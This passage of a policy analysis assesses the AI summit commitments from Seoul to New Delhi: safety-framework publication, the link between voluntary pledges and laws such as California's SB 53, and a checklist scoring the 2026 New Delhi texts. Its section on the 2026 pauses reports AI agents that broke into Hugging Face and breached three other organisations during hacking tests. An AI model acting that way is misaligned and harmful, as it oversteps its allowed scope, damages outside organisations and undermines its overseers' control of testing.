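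The optimum of 16 is also open to question. It is the text's own target, and Helm and Sprinz advise against using such targets because parties can meet an undemanding one and appear highly effective. Measuring the quality of the frameworks instead would give a much lower score. The median framework scores 18 per cent on the scale used by Stelling and colleagues, so even if the median would have been zero without Seoul, the agreement's score would be only 0.18 with full marks as the optimum.

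Some researchers dislike counterfactuals for this reason, and one whom Helm and Sprinz quote complains of "more or less informed speculation". But anyone who says that Seoul worked, or that it made no difference, has already assumed a figure for the first column, and using the formula requires them to write it down.

### Evidence on the missing number

The deadline gives some evidence that Seoul mattered. In August 2024, three months after the summit, METR's comparison of the existing frameworks covered three. By the end of the Paris summit the following February, Wildeford had praised new ones from Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI. xAI released only a draft and took another six months to finish it, which suggests that it was hurrying to meet a date. Release dates clustered in the last days before 10 February would be stronger evidence than dates spread evenly since August, so the date on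 each document is worth checking.

A deadline can make companies publish sooner without increasing the number that eventually publish. If Microsoft would have written its framework in late 2025 anyway, the Seoul commitments led it to publish ten months earlier but did not add it to the companies that had published by December. The estimate of how many companies would have published without the agreement should therefore be lower for an assessment made in February 2025 than for a later one, and the earlier assessment will find a larger effect.

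Companies that never signed the Seoul commitments provide a rough comparison group. All twelve companies on METR's list of published frameworks signed, either in Seoul or afterwards. Six companies accepted the White House commitments but not the Seoul ones, and none of them is on the list. Neither are Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, which did not sign either. The split is clear, but the comparison has the same weakness as von Stein's drug trial, because some of the White House companies hardly develop models of their own and so had less reason either to sign in Seoul or to write a framework.

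The effect of signing disappears in a comparison of Chinese companies alone. Zhipu signed in Seoul, and MiniMax and 01.AI signed later, but none of the three had published a framework by December 2025, so they look the same as Chinese non-signatories. For these companies, nationality seems to explain the gap better than signing does.

Seventeen Chinese companies signed domestic commitments in December 2024, pledging to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. According to Zhang and colleagues, five more joined in July 2025, when an industry association updated the text and extended it to the misuse of AI in "frontier fields". METR's reading list includes an article by the Carnegie Endowment on how closely these promises mirror the Seoul ones.

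The resemblance may have arisen because Seoul provided a model for Chinese companies, in which case a score based on the sixteen signatories misses part of the summit's influence. Companies everywhere may instead have been coming under pressure to make similar promises, in which case the no-agreement figure should go up. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit that was not among the Seoul signatories, published a detailed framework with the social enterprise Concordia AI. It includes "red lines" for dangerous capabilities and is meant as an example for other developers. The idea of a safety framework had clearly spread to China by then, but it could just as easily have come from Anthropic's document as from a summit.

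Law is the strongest rival explanation for the later frameworks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appeared in July 2025, California passed its law on frontier AI in September and New York followed in December. Both state laws require large developers to publish a framework. None of these texts was final when the Seoul deadline passed, so they explain little of the rush to publish before the Paris summit, except at companies that anticipated them. They could well explain why xAI finished its draft in August 2025. Since California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, the biggest American companies would have needed a framework whatever they had promised in Seoul.

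The evidence suggests that the Seoul agreement led several companies to publish earlier than they otherwise would have, and perhaps led a few to publish that otherwise wouldn't have at all. It seems reasonable to estimate that, without the agreement, not many more than 3 companies would have published by February 2025. For December 2025, an estimate of 8 is easier to defend, and that number will have kept rising as the laws took effect.

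Interviews could narrow the range inexpensively. Helm and Sprinz had researchers in ten countries interview at least one senior expert each from government, environmental groups and universities, then averaged the answers with those of a specialist who knew the whole region. Researchers could similarly ask company policy staff, the British and Korean officials who announced the commitments, and outside critics which of the sixteen companies would have published by a given date without Seoul. Each group would have biases, but not all in the same direction.

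### The pauses of 2026 and the limits on GPT-6 Astra

In the summer of 2026, two companies that had signed in Seoul each decided to stop some of their work for safety reasons, and a third decision limited access to a very capable model. All three decisions look like the conduct the summits were meant to encourage, so they are a good test of how much credit the summits deserve.

In July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). This is very weak evidence of any summit's influence, because the break-in is enough to explain the pause. A company whose software has just attacked another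 business has to think about lawsuits, customers and regulators, and would have had the same reasons to stop without the Seoul summit. An assessor could still mark the pause as compliance with the spirit of clause IV, because OpenAI had promised to stop when it could not control a risk.

The timing of Anthropic's pause makes it more revealing. On 30 July the company disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A month later, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It had removed its own pledge to pause from its framework in February, so it evidently did not need that pledge to pause for a few weeks after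 an embarrassing incident. Clause IV still applied to Anthropic on paper, but an immediate problem again explains the pause better than a two-year-old promise does. A summit's influence would be easier to see if a company paused for a long time without such an incident, while a competitor was catching up.

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra is the best candidate for a real effect, because the company acted under a written rule. Its framework, as METR quotes it, requires adequate safeguards before release for models with "High" dangerous capabilities, and even during development for those at the "Critical" level. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra would reach the Critical level for hacking, and it paused internal Astra work that did not meet its stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).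 On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached that level and said only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

The decision follows the framework closely, so the framework probably mattered. It is much less clear that the Seoul commitments did. OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023, five months before it signed the commitments, and would presumably have had a framework in 2026 without them. The Hugging Face attack had also just shown what OpenAI's agents could do. California's law now allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, so OpenAI had a legal reason to follow the framework as well as a voluntary one.

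The Seoul commitments could still have helped by making the framework harder to abandon. A company that has promised governments to keep such a document has more to lose by dropping it than a company that wrote one on its own initiative. OpenAI rewrote its framework in 2025, and a record of that revision could show whether anyone argued for keeping the Critical level because of the company's Seoul commitments.

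## Whether voluntary agreements lead to binding rules or delay them

California has made safety frameworks, previously voluntary, a legal duty for the largest developers. Defenders of weak declarations say they are meant to work this way, with governments agreeing on something voluntary that legislators later make binding. Opponents think a voluntary promise gives a government something to announce instead of a law. Both claims are causal, so their truth depends on what legislators would have done without the promise.

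If declarations lead to law, legislators should borrow their wording or cite them as a precedent, and companies should be less opposed to bills that repeat promises they have already made. Signs that declarations are replacing law would include ministers citing them when asked why there is no bill, and companies supporting a pledge while opposing a bill that repeats it. The order of events is weak evidence, because a law that follows a summit might have passed anyway. Declarations may also lead to law in some countries and replace it in others.

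*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), by Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, explains how voluntary agreements can lead to binding rules. Binding rules make promises more believable, but they take longer to negotiate, restrict governments more and are risky when nobody understands the problem well. Soft law lets governments learn first, and can be a stage on the way to hard law. For example, in 1989 two UN agencies set up a voluntary procedure for getting an importing country's consent to shipments of dangerous chemicals, and in 1998 governments turned it into a treaty, the Rotterdam Convention. But Abbott and Snidal also argue that governments often choose soft law because it suits them better, so a declaration won't necessarily lead to binding rules.

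Kal Raustiala's *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005) argues that negotiators can trade legal form (whether an agreement is binding) against substance (how much it requires) and structure (how it is monitored and enforced). A government that has to accept a legal duty may insist on an easier duty or weaker checks, so a binding agreement can require less than a pledge would have. It therefore matters which of the Seoul commitments became law, as well as whether any did.

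### How the safety framework became law

The Seoul text took over a practice that three companies already had, and legislators in Europe and America then took it further.

The summits had the least influence on the EU's AI Act. Member states gave it their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul meeting opened, and it already required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The code of practice of July 2025 sets out one way to meet that duty, and asks developers for a "Safety and Security Framework". The Act required the code's drafters to take account of "international approaches", which could include the Seoul commitments, though the Act doesn't name them. The EU would have had binding rules without any summit, and at most Seoul helped to supply the framework as a way of meeting them.

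Meta's conduct also counts against the idea that a promise softens resistance to law. It signed the Seoul commitments but refused to sign the European code, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. (Signing is optional, but a developer that stays out still has to show that it complies with the Act.)

California's SB 53, of September 2025, is better evidence that voluntary agreements prepare the way for binding rules. In the bill's opening findings, the legislature stated that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that their reporting was too uneven to protect the public. It cited company practice, not the Seoul summit. The findings also draw on an expert report that Governor Gavin Newsom had commissioned. Tino Cuéllar, one of the report's three lead authors, had welcomed the Seoul commitments, so the summit could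 have had some influence through him.

The Seoul commitments probably also helped in a less visible way. In May 2024 only three companies had frameworks, too few for a legislator to call them industry practice. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs around the Seoul deadline. If the deadline led them to publish sooner, it helped make the California finding true, and a bill is easier to pass when it requires what companies already do.

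New York's RAISE Act is less directly linked to the Seoul summit than California's law is. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she presented it as building on the California law. Illinois's SB 315 brings the same approach to a third state. Its drafters could copy wording from the other two states and had little need for a summit text, so the bill adds almost nothing to the evidence about the summit's influence.

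The promise in clause IV of the Seoul text to withhold a dangerous model has made much less progress toward becoming law in California. Three months after the summit, the state's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, although both had signed clause IV. They had other objections to it, including OpenAI's argument that such rules should be federal. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but lets them decide how much risk is too much.

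This is close to the trade-off Raustiala described, because California made the less demanding promise, to publish, into law and left the more demanding one voluntary. It is still fair to say that voluntary agreements prepared the way for California's law, as long as supporters of that view credit the companies' own practice first and apply the claim only to the duty to publish.

### Two American pledges

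The American federal government has obtained voluntary pledges from AI companies twice, with opposite results. The companies that made the 2023 White House commitments said they intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force, according to Wang and colleagues. About three months after the first companies signed, President Biden issued an executive order with some binding requirements. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the pledge, says officials "recognised in 2023 that voluntary pledges alone would not be enough" (Sanger, 2026, *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the pledges were never revoked.

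The Trump administration has since been willing to endorse voluntary texts. It rejected "global governance of AI" at the New Delhi summit but signed the summit's declaration. The declaration fits that position because it recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". Free Malaysia Today reports that the United States also signed a bilateral declaration with India during the summit, promising an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation".

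Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems. The accord shows what a voluntary text can look like when the government behind it does not want a law. Because it is a national document, it is not evidence of what the summits achieved.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, written by a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies for the American government, notes that the signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. The former official writes that a government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could ever show that a company had broken such a promise. The accord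 uses "will" only where the companies promise to meet regularly to set standards. Wheeler (2026), in the Brookings Institution's *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

Sanger points out that companies committed in the accord to having outside experts inside their development process, with the power to raise the alarm, which the 2023 pledges did not include. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* quotes the accord's closing remark that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The remark sets no date and commits nobody to proposing anything, though a defender could call it preparation for binding rules.

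One company's position makes it more plausible that voluntary agreements substitute for binding rules. In mid-September Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that regulating every American frontier developer, with compulsory transparency and outside audits, would be most effective. Two weeks later he signed a pledge that included neither measure. But Trump's opposition to such laws more likely explains both the lack of a federal one and the weak accord. He had opposed them for years, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state ones, so the pledge did not cause the lack of a federal law. The accord may still reduce pressure on him, since he can now point to it when someone asks what he is doing about AI.

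Biden and Trump used similar voluntary agreements, and companies that signed under one president also signed under the other. The presidents differed in whether they meant to follow the agreements with binding rules.

### The call for mandatory testing

On 21 September, eight days before the accord, the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister launched a group of leaders' appeal for stronger measures. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) calls for "mandatory pre-deployment testing", evaluators with enough access to assess the risks, and shared reporting of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses set capability thresholds. No text from the four AI summits called for measures this strong.

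In *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, Stanciuc (2026) counts 21 countries and the European Commission. The Finnish list has 22 names, but two are Finland's president and prime minister, so it contains 20 countries and the Commission. Another country may have joined before the Dutch government published the call a day later, or someone may have counted Finland twice.

The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported that the leaders urged "binding safety measures". The text of their call is less clear. They address the demand for mandatory testing to companies, which cannot pass laws, and ask governments only to develop and coordinate standards. No leader promises legislation. As Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes, the call itself is not binding and creates no agency or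 testing regime.

Ten of the twenty signatories had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and the other ten, including Norway, Finland, Denmark and South Africa, had not. The United States and China did not sign, nor did any of the four countries that have hosted an AI summit (Britain, South Korea, France and India). Eight of the signatories are EU members, where the AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them. These eight had binding rules before they signed this declaration, and they are partly asking other countries to adopt them too.

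Seven weeks later, on 9 November, President Macron hosted a follow-up meeting, online and in person in Paris, that produced another declaration, separate from the 2025 summit statement. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies as signatories. By the next morning, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, with Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain added, and nine companies, without Japan's Sakana AI. That list includes only five of the twenty September countries and does not include the Commission.

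| Text | Countries | US | China | UK | France | What it asks on testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Developers have a strong responsibility for safety, including by testing |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 86 at publication, later 90 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No requirement; supports voluntary measures by industry |
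| Call for control, September 2026 | 20 | No | No | No | No | Mandatory testing before release |
| Paris declaration, November 2026 | 9 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Developers support outside evaluation "as appropriate" |

The text with the most demanding testing provisions is the only one that none of the four large powers signed. That fits Raustiala's argument, though the call was new and still open for signature. The same week, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global agreement of his own.

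The demand for testing became weaker between September and November. In the Paris declaration, developers commit to supporting independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and again "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices". Other parts are firmer. Developers commit to having mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training, and signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. This ties a voluntary text to national law, as the preparation account would predict, but the clause requires little in a country whose authorities have set no such standards.

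The declaration also names the Seoul commitments among the efforts that "laid the groundwork" for it. This is the clearest acknowledgement of Seoul in these later texts, but the declaration is also voluntary. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that Google and Meta did not sign and that the French safety group CeSIA thought the text was too weak. The signatories agreed no common limit on risk, so a company has a duty to install a shutdown switch, but there is no shared rule on when to use it.

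### Britain's missing bill

Britain should have been the country where voluntary agreements were most likely to lead to binding rules. Its government had hosted the first summit and obtained promises of early access to models. In July 2024, Labour won an election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, so British politicians still supported a law after two summits.

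The bill then stalled. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised to "shortly launch a consultation", but more than a year later this had not happened, according to PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*. In December 2025 Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025) reported that his successor, Liz Kendall, had all but confirmed there would be no bill. When a member of Parliament asked for a timetable the following month, the minister replied that the government "does not speculate on legislation", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in July 2026 a minister answered a similar question in the House of Lords by pointing to a planned "regulation for growth Bill" and to the institute's work. The government's AI update of 7 September listed no frontier AI bill. A day later,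 Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that ministers were still "exploring" narrower measures.

None of these answers gave the summit commitments as the reason for waiting. The *Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration, and the emphasis on growth is consistent with that. Up to this point, there was little sign that the declarations had caused Britain's delay.

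That changed on 30 November 2026, when a parliamentary committee asked Burnham about an AI bill. He indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" at its summit in November 2027, when Britain will hold the presidency. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes four guardrails: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and use for good purposes. The government has set no date for a bill. If ministers wait for the compact, the law that Labour promised in 2024 will be more than three years late by the time they introduce it.

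Burnham, a head of government, is using a future voluntary agreement as a reason to put off a law, as the substitution account predicts. He argues that most of the companies are foreign and would find a common standard harder to avoid. He also conceded that governments might have to start on safeguards before the summit.

His government started in October, when it proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and penalise companies that refuse. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) thinks Parliament had too little time to examine the clause and fears that it would slow British access to new models. She cites GovAI's finding that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States. Britain had no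 law on frontier AI, so that figure is weak evidence of what such a law would do. Burnham accepts that the cyber bill does not cover the wider problems of AI, but if the clause becomes law, Britain will have some of the powers over testing that Sunak tried to obtain by agreement.

The larger plan depends on the United States, a member of the G20. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports Burnham's proposal alongside Trump's remark that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Unless Trump changes his mind, any compact he signs is likely to be mild. A British bill before November 2027, or a promise in the compact to pass national laws by a set date, would be good evidence that Burnham's plan is preparing the way for legislation.

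## A full assessment of the New Delhi declaration and commitments

The New Delhi texts are the most recent from the summit series, and their signatories will meet again in Geneva in 2027. The texts are short enough to assess in full by setting criteria, reading what the parties agreed to do, scoring it and checking whether they have done it.

### A checklist of eight criteria

A promise is easy to check if it meets these criteria, each given with the evidence that would satisfy it.

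- A named actor: the text identifies the government or company that has to do the work.
- A checkable action: an outsider can see whether it happened, for example by finding a report online.
- A deadline: after a certain date, the actor is late.
- A baseline: the parties recorded the position on the day they signed, such as how many languages a company already tested.
- A reporting duty: each party has to publish what it has done, at a stated time and place.
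- An independent checker: somebody outside the parties' control can see the evidence and publish a verdict.
- A consequence for failure: something happens to a party that does nothing, even if the host only publishes its name.
- A demand beyond existing practice: at least some parties have to do something they were not already doing.

These criteria are demanding but not impossible for a voluntary text to meet. The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework clearly meets four of them. It names who will act, specifies an action that can be checked, sets a deadline and, for most signatories, goes beyond existing practice, which is a simple test of depth.

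### What governments agreed

The declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs has seven short thematic sections, nearly all of which present a voluntary project. In the section on access to AI resources, governments take note of the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. In the section on economic growth and social good, they take note of the Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of AI projects that other countries could copy. The section on secure and trusted AI introduces the Trusted AI Commons. The other four cover a network of scientific institutions, a platform for exchanging advice on social uses of AI, principles for retraining workers, and principles for saving energy.

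The declaration uses weak verbs throughout. Governments "take note" in six places and recognise something in six others, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times. They say they "will" do something only once, which is to "work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity. The declaration contains no date later than the summit.

Officials had settled this wording before the leaders arrived. A draft from 10 February, six days before the summit opened, matches the final text except for a few grammar corrections and the blanks left for signatories' names (Council of the EU, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026).

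Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the declaration had no concrete commitments. This is true of the declaration itself, but some of the projects it mentions have separate, more detailed documents.

The Trusted AI Commons is the best developed of the projects linked to the declaration, and the closest to AI safety. CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from an Indian think tank, describes it as an open repository of benchmarks, auditing tools and red-teaming methods. India hosts a small secretariat, and an informal steering group meets twice a year. Countries may use and adapt what they need, and none of it is binding. By the end of February, UNICEF and 22 of the 90 countries behind the declaration had endorsed the Commons. Those countries included Britain, France, Japan, Brazil and Nigeria, but not the United States.

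The Charter, another voluntary and non-binding framework, is vaguer. The Asia Group says the Charter commits nations to expanding affordable access, but in the declaration governments say only that it would promote access. The number of endorsers is also uncertain. CPPR counts 22 countries, while *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie India essay collection, counts 25 countries and international organisations. Both could be correct if the larger figure includes organisations or later endorsers.

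### What companies agreed

Thirteen companies endorsed the two New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group names eleven of the companies, including Amazon, Cohere and those already mentioned.

In one commitment, companies promised to publish statistics from anonymised data on how people use AI, either directly or through international collaborations (Kumar, 2026, *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?*). The Indian government wants the figures to show how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity.

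The other commitment is about testing AI systems across languages and cultures. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* lists it as "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations". Companies pledged to develop tools and benchmarks for languages that existing tests cover poorly. They keep "flexibility in choice of tools and evaluation methodologies", according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*.

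### Scoring the texts

The table applies the checklist to the declaration, the two government projects and the two company commitments. All scores except the declaration's are based on published descriptions, and some could change if checked against the exact wording.

| Criterion | Declaration | Trusted AI Commons | Charter | Companies: usage data | Companies: language tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
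| Named actor | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Checkable action | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Deadline | No | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Baseline | No | No | No | No | No |
| Reporting duty | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Independent checker | No | No | No | No | No |
| Consequence for failure | No | No | No | No | No |
| Beyond existing practice | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |

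The declaration gets "partly" for naming an actor because it lists everyone who endorsed it but gives none of them a task. The Trusted AI Commons does give India the task of running the secretariat. The Commons gets "partly" for a deadline because its steering group has a timetable but the platform has no opening date.

The least certain "yes" in the table is for the usage data deadline, which comes from The Asia Group. Kumar's article describes the minister's announcement in some detail but mentions no date. If the consultancy inferred the deadline instead of reading it in the text, the score drops to "no", since companies would have no deadline to meet.

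The commitment to publish usage data is also arguably not fully checkable. A company could satisfy its wording with a single chart. Thirteen companies could publish one joint report, and outsiders would be unable to tell which of them had supplied anything useful.

Reasonable people could disagree about how to rate the commitment on language tests. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call it a "clear, albeit nonbinding, requirement" to evaluate models in several languages, and a massive step forward. They work at civil society groups and universities that had pressed for such a commitment. But their article also shows that a company could do very little and still claim to have met it. Many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one existing benchmark, and companies often use tests translated from English. A health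 test written for the West and translated into Hindi may have little about tuberculosis, which is common in India, so a model could pass it and still serve its users badly. Running that test once would count as a multilingual evaluation. "Partly" seems a fair rating because the action is visible but has no minimum standard.

Companies are rated "partly" on reporting because The Asia Group writes that progress is "expected" to appear through channels such as the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima process, which is itself voluntary. Governments plan to make the framework easier to use and bring in more participants, according to the OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting Co-Chairs' Summary Statement 2026* (2026). This would help, but companies can still ignore the framework without breaking any rule.

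The commitments also require little new work from the largest signatories. Anthropic had been publishing reports on how people use its models since February 2025, and OpenAI released a large study of ChatGPT use that September. Bhatia and colleagues note that Microsoft had already helped create a set of health tests with Indian community health workers. The commitments require more of companies that had done neither, probably including some of the Indian start-ups. The Trusted AI Commons is rated "partly" for a similar reason, since the OECD already runs an online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI that the Commons is to draw on.

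No item has a baseline, an independent checker or a consequence for failure. A baseline would have been the easiest of these to add, because each company could have listed, when signing, the languages in which it already tested its models. Without such a list, a company that tests in thirty languages in 2027 can present all thirty as the result of the New Delhi commitments.

### Delivery by December 2026

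Ten months after the summit, a promise may be unfulfilled for different reasons, so this section labels them separately. "Not done" means the deadline has passed and the promised action did not happen. "Not yet due" means there is still time. "No public evidence" means somebody has searched where the evidence ought to be, such as the platform's own site and the companies' reports, and found none. A lack of news coverage is not enough for this label, because newspapers seldom report that a website has opened or a committee has met. "Unconfirmed" means the item has been neither confirmed nor ruled out.

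| Item | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Charter, framework for the Trusted AI Commons and guiding principles | At the summit | Delivered as documents |
| Global AI Impact Commons | No date | Delivered in a first version by April |
| Call for tools for the Trusted AI Commons | Submissions by 31 March 2026 | Delivered by the OECD |
| Trusted AI Commons open to users | No date | Unconfirmed |
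| First steering group meeting of the Trusted AI Commons | About August 2026, if the six months ran from the summit | Unconfirmed |
| Science network and social empowerment platform | No date | Unconfirmed |
| Company usage data | Geneva summit, 2027 | Not yet due |
| Company language tests | No date | Some projects announced; results unconfirmed |
| 20,000 more AI chips for India's public scheme | About August 2026 | Unconfirmed |
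| 100,000 AI chips in India | End of 2026 | Not yet due |

No item deserves a rating of "not done", but this is a modest achievement because so few items had deadlines. No item deserves "no public evidence" yet either. The steering group could receive that rating even if it meets as intended, because it is informal and has no duty to publish minutes.

Most of what governments had delivered by the end of the summit was documents. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* includes the Charter, the framework for the Trusted AI Commons, and principles on skills and on efficient AI. The seven working groups had written these documents beforehand, so governments were taking note of existing work. Treating the same documents as evidence that governments later carried out the declaration would count them twice.

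The Global AI Impact Commons went further. By April, it had entries in a standard format that listed each project's results, partners and resources, according to Singh and colleagues. One entry covers Adalat AI, a tool used in Indian courtrooms and now being tested in African countries with a similar legal tradition. India hoped for this kind of exchange, but Singh and colleagues don't indicate that the African courts found the tool through the Commons. A government finding a project there and adopting it would be better evidence of success.

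Carnegie India helped build this platform, as the essay discloses, but its researchers still warn that the Commons could become an unreliable archive without permanent funding and regular updates. They also suggest adding failed projects. A collection of only successes can mislead a health ministry about how often such projects work.

The clearest follow-up on the Trusted AI Commons is the OECD's request for open-source tools, which closed on 31 March. The OECD still described the platform as forthcoming at that point.

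The Asia Group reports that Anthropic announced work on locally relevant evaluations with Adalat AI, Karya and Digital Green. Published scores from those evaluations would be good evidence that the company had met the commitment, but the announcement alone is not, particularly as it came in the same week as the commitment and may have been in preparation for months.

Global Network Initiative's *Reflections and Recommendations* advises future summits to review earlier commitments as well as announce new ones. Before the summit opens, Switzerland could do this with little effort by asking each of the thirteen companies for a link to its usage data and language results.

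### Judged by safety, and by access and development

The New Delhi texts do badly on safety. Singh and colleagues counted references to AI safety in each summit's declaration and found 15 at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, 6 in Paris and none in New Delhi. But word counts are a crude measure, and the working group behind the Trusted AI Commons was called "Safe and Trusted AI". According to the same essays, it proposed an "AI Safety Commons", which appears to be the project that governments endorsed as the Trusted AI Commons. Countries without their own testing institutes could benefit a good deal from free tools for finding a model's weaknesses. But governments can choose not to use them, and developers don't have to allow their use on unreleased models.

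Neither of the two company pledges commits companies to look for severe risks or hold back a dangerous model, although Nolan's article covers them under a heading about safety commitments. The language tests are the closest to a safety measure, because safeguards tuned mainly in English can fail in other languages. But the tests would only detect those failures if companies checked what a model refuses to do as well as how well it answers.

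The Indian government could fairly reply that it had a different goal. It wanted more countries to have affordable access to AI and to use it for health, farming, education and public services. By that standard, the language commitment is central, usage data could help a labour ministry plan training courses, and the Global AI Impact Commons is a real, if small, result.

India has also set itself firmer targets than any in the declaration, specifying who will act, a number, a date and a baseline. In November 2025, Millennium Post's *MeitY's AI ecosystem multidimensional* reported that a public scheme offered users more than 38,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, for 65 rupees (less than a US dollar) an hour. At the summit, the government previewed plans to buy another 20,000 within six months, The Asia Group reports. Singh and colleagues give the target as 100,000 by the end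 of 2026.

Whether the target of 100,000 chips will be met by the new year is still open to argument. The 20,000 extra chips would bring the public scheme to about 58,000, leaving 42,000 to find. The Asia Group also lists private plans for roughly 21,000 GPUs at one Indian company and more than 20,000 at another. Adding those would bring the total to about 99,000, just short of the target. But that sum may count some chips twice, since the public scheme works with private providers, and it may include chips that have been announced but not installed. An assessor should decide before January whether private chips count, and include only those in service.

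But most of this computing power will serve India. The summit mainly offered other developing countries information, such as playbooks, principles and examples. At the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion global fund on AI. The declaration doesn't mention a fund, and no government promises in it to give another country money, chips or staff. In October 2026 India launched a handbook on making data available for AI training without handing it over, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy*. Supporters hope the method will work across borders, but for now it is an Indian policy, not a summit commitment.

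Development also has drawbacks that the declaration addresses only briefly. Singh and colleagues cite a forecast that water use by Indian data centres will more than double between 2025 and 2030, with most of the centres in cities already short of water. India endorsed the voluntary principles on efficient AI, but its national guidelines for greener data centres carry no penalty. A rule on water use at the new sites would be strong evidence that the principles had an effect.

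Judging the summit on access and development instead of safety therefore improves the verdict somewhat. On safety, the texts contain almost no commitments that a signatory could break. On access and development, there is one working platform, a company commitment due in 2027, and a serious national programme in India that might well have gone ahead without the summit. The missing deadlines and baselines are as much of a problem under one standard as the other, since nobody can tell whether access has widened without knowing how wide it was in February 2026.

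### A clause that could be checked in Geneva

The clause on the Trusted AI Commons is a good one to rewrite because it matters to both standards. In the original, governments write that they "recognize the development of the voluntary and non-binding Trusted AI Commons". A government can do this without lifting a finger. The following version would still be voluntary:

> At least sixty days before the Geneva summit opens, India will open the Trusted AI Commons to the public, and each government that has endorsed it will have added at least one test of an AI system's safety or reliability. Tests that were in the OECD's catalogue on 21 February 2026 do not count. At least half of the tests will be in languages other than English, and native speakers will have written them. India will publish a list of all contributions by country. An evaluator chosen by Switzerland that had no part in building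 the platform will try out twenty of the tests and publish the results when the summit opens. Switzerland will also publish the names of the governments that contributed nothing.

This specifies who has to do what, so nobody has to argue about whether cooperation has deepened. The OECD's catalogue serves as the baseline, which stops a government from submitting something it already had. Requiring native speakers to write the tests addresses the problem with translated tests that Bhatia and colleagues describe. The penalty is mild, but governments care how they appear on such lists.

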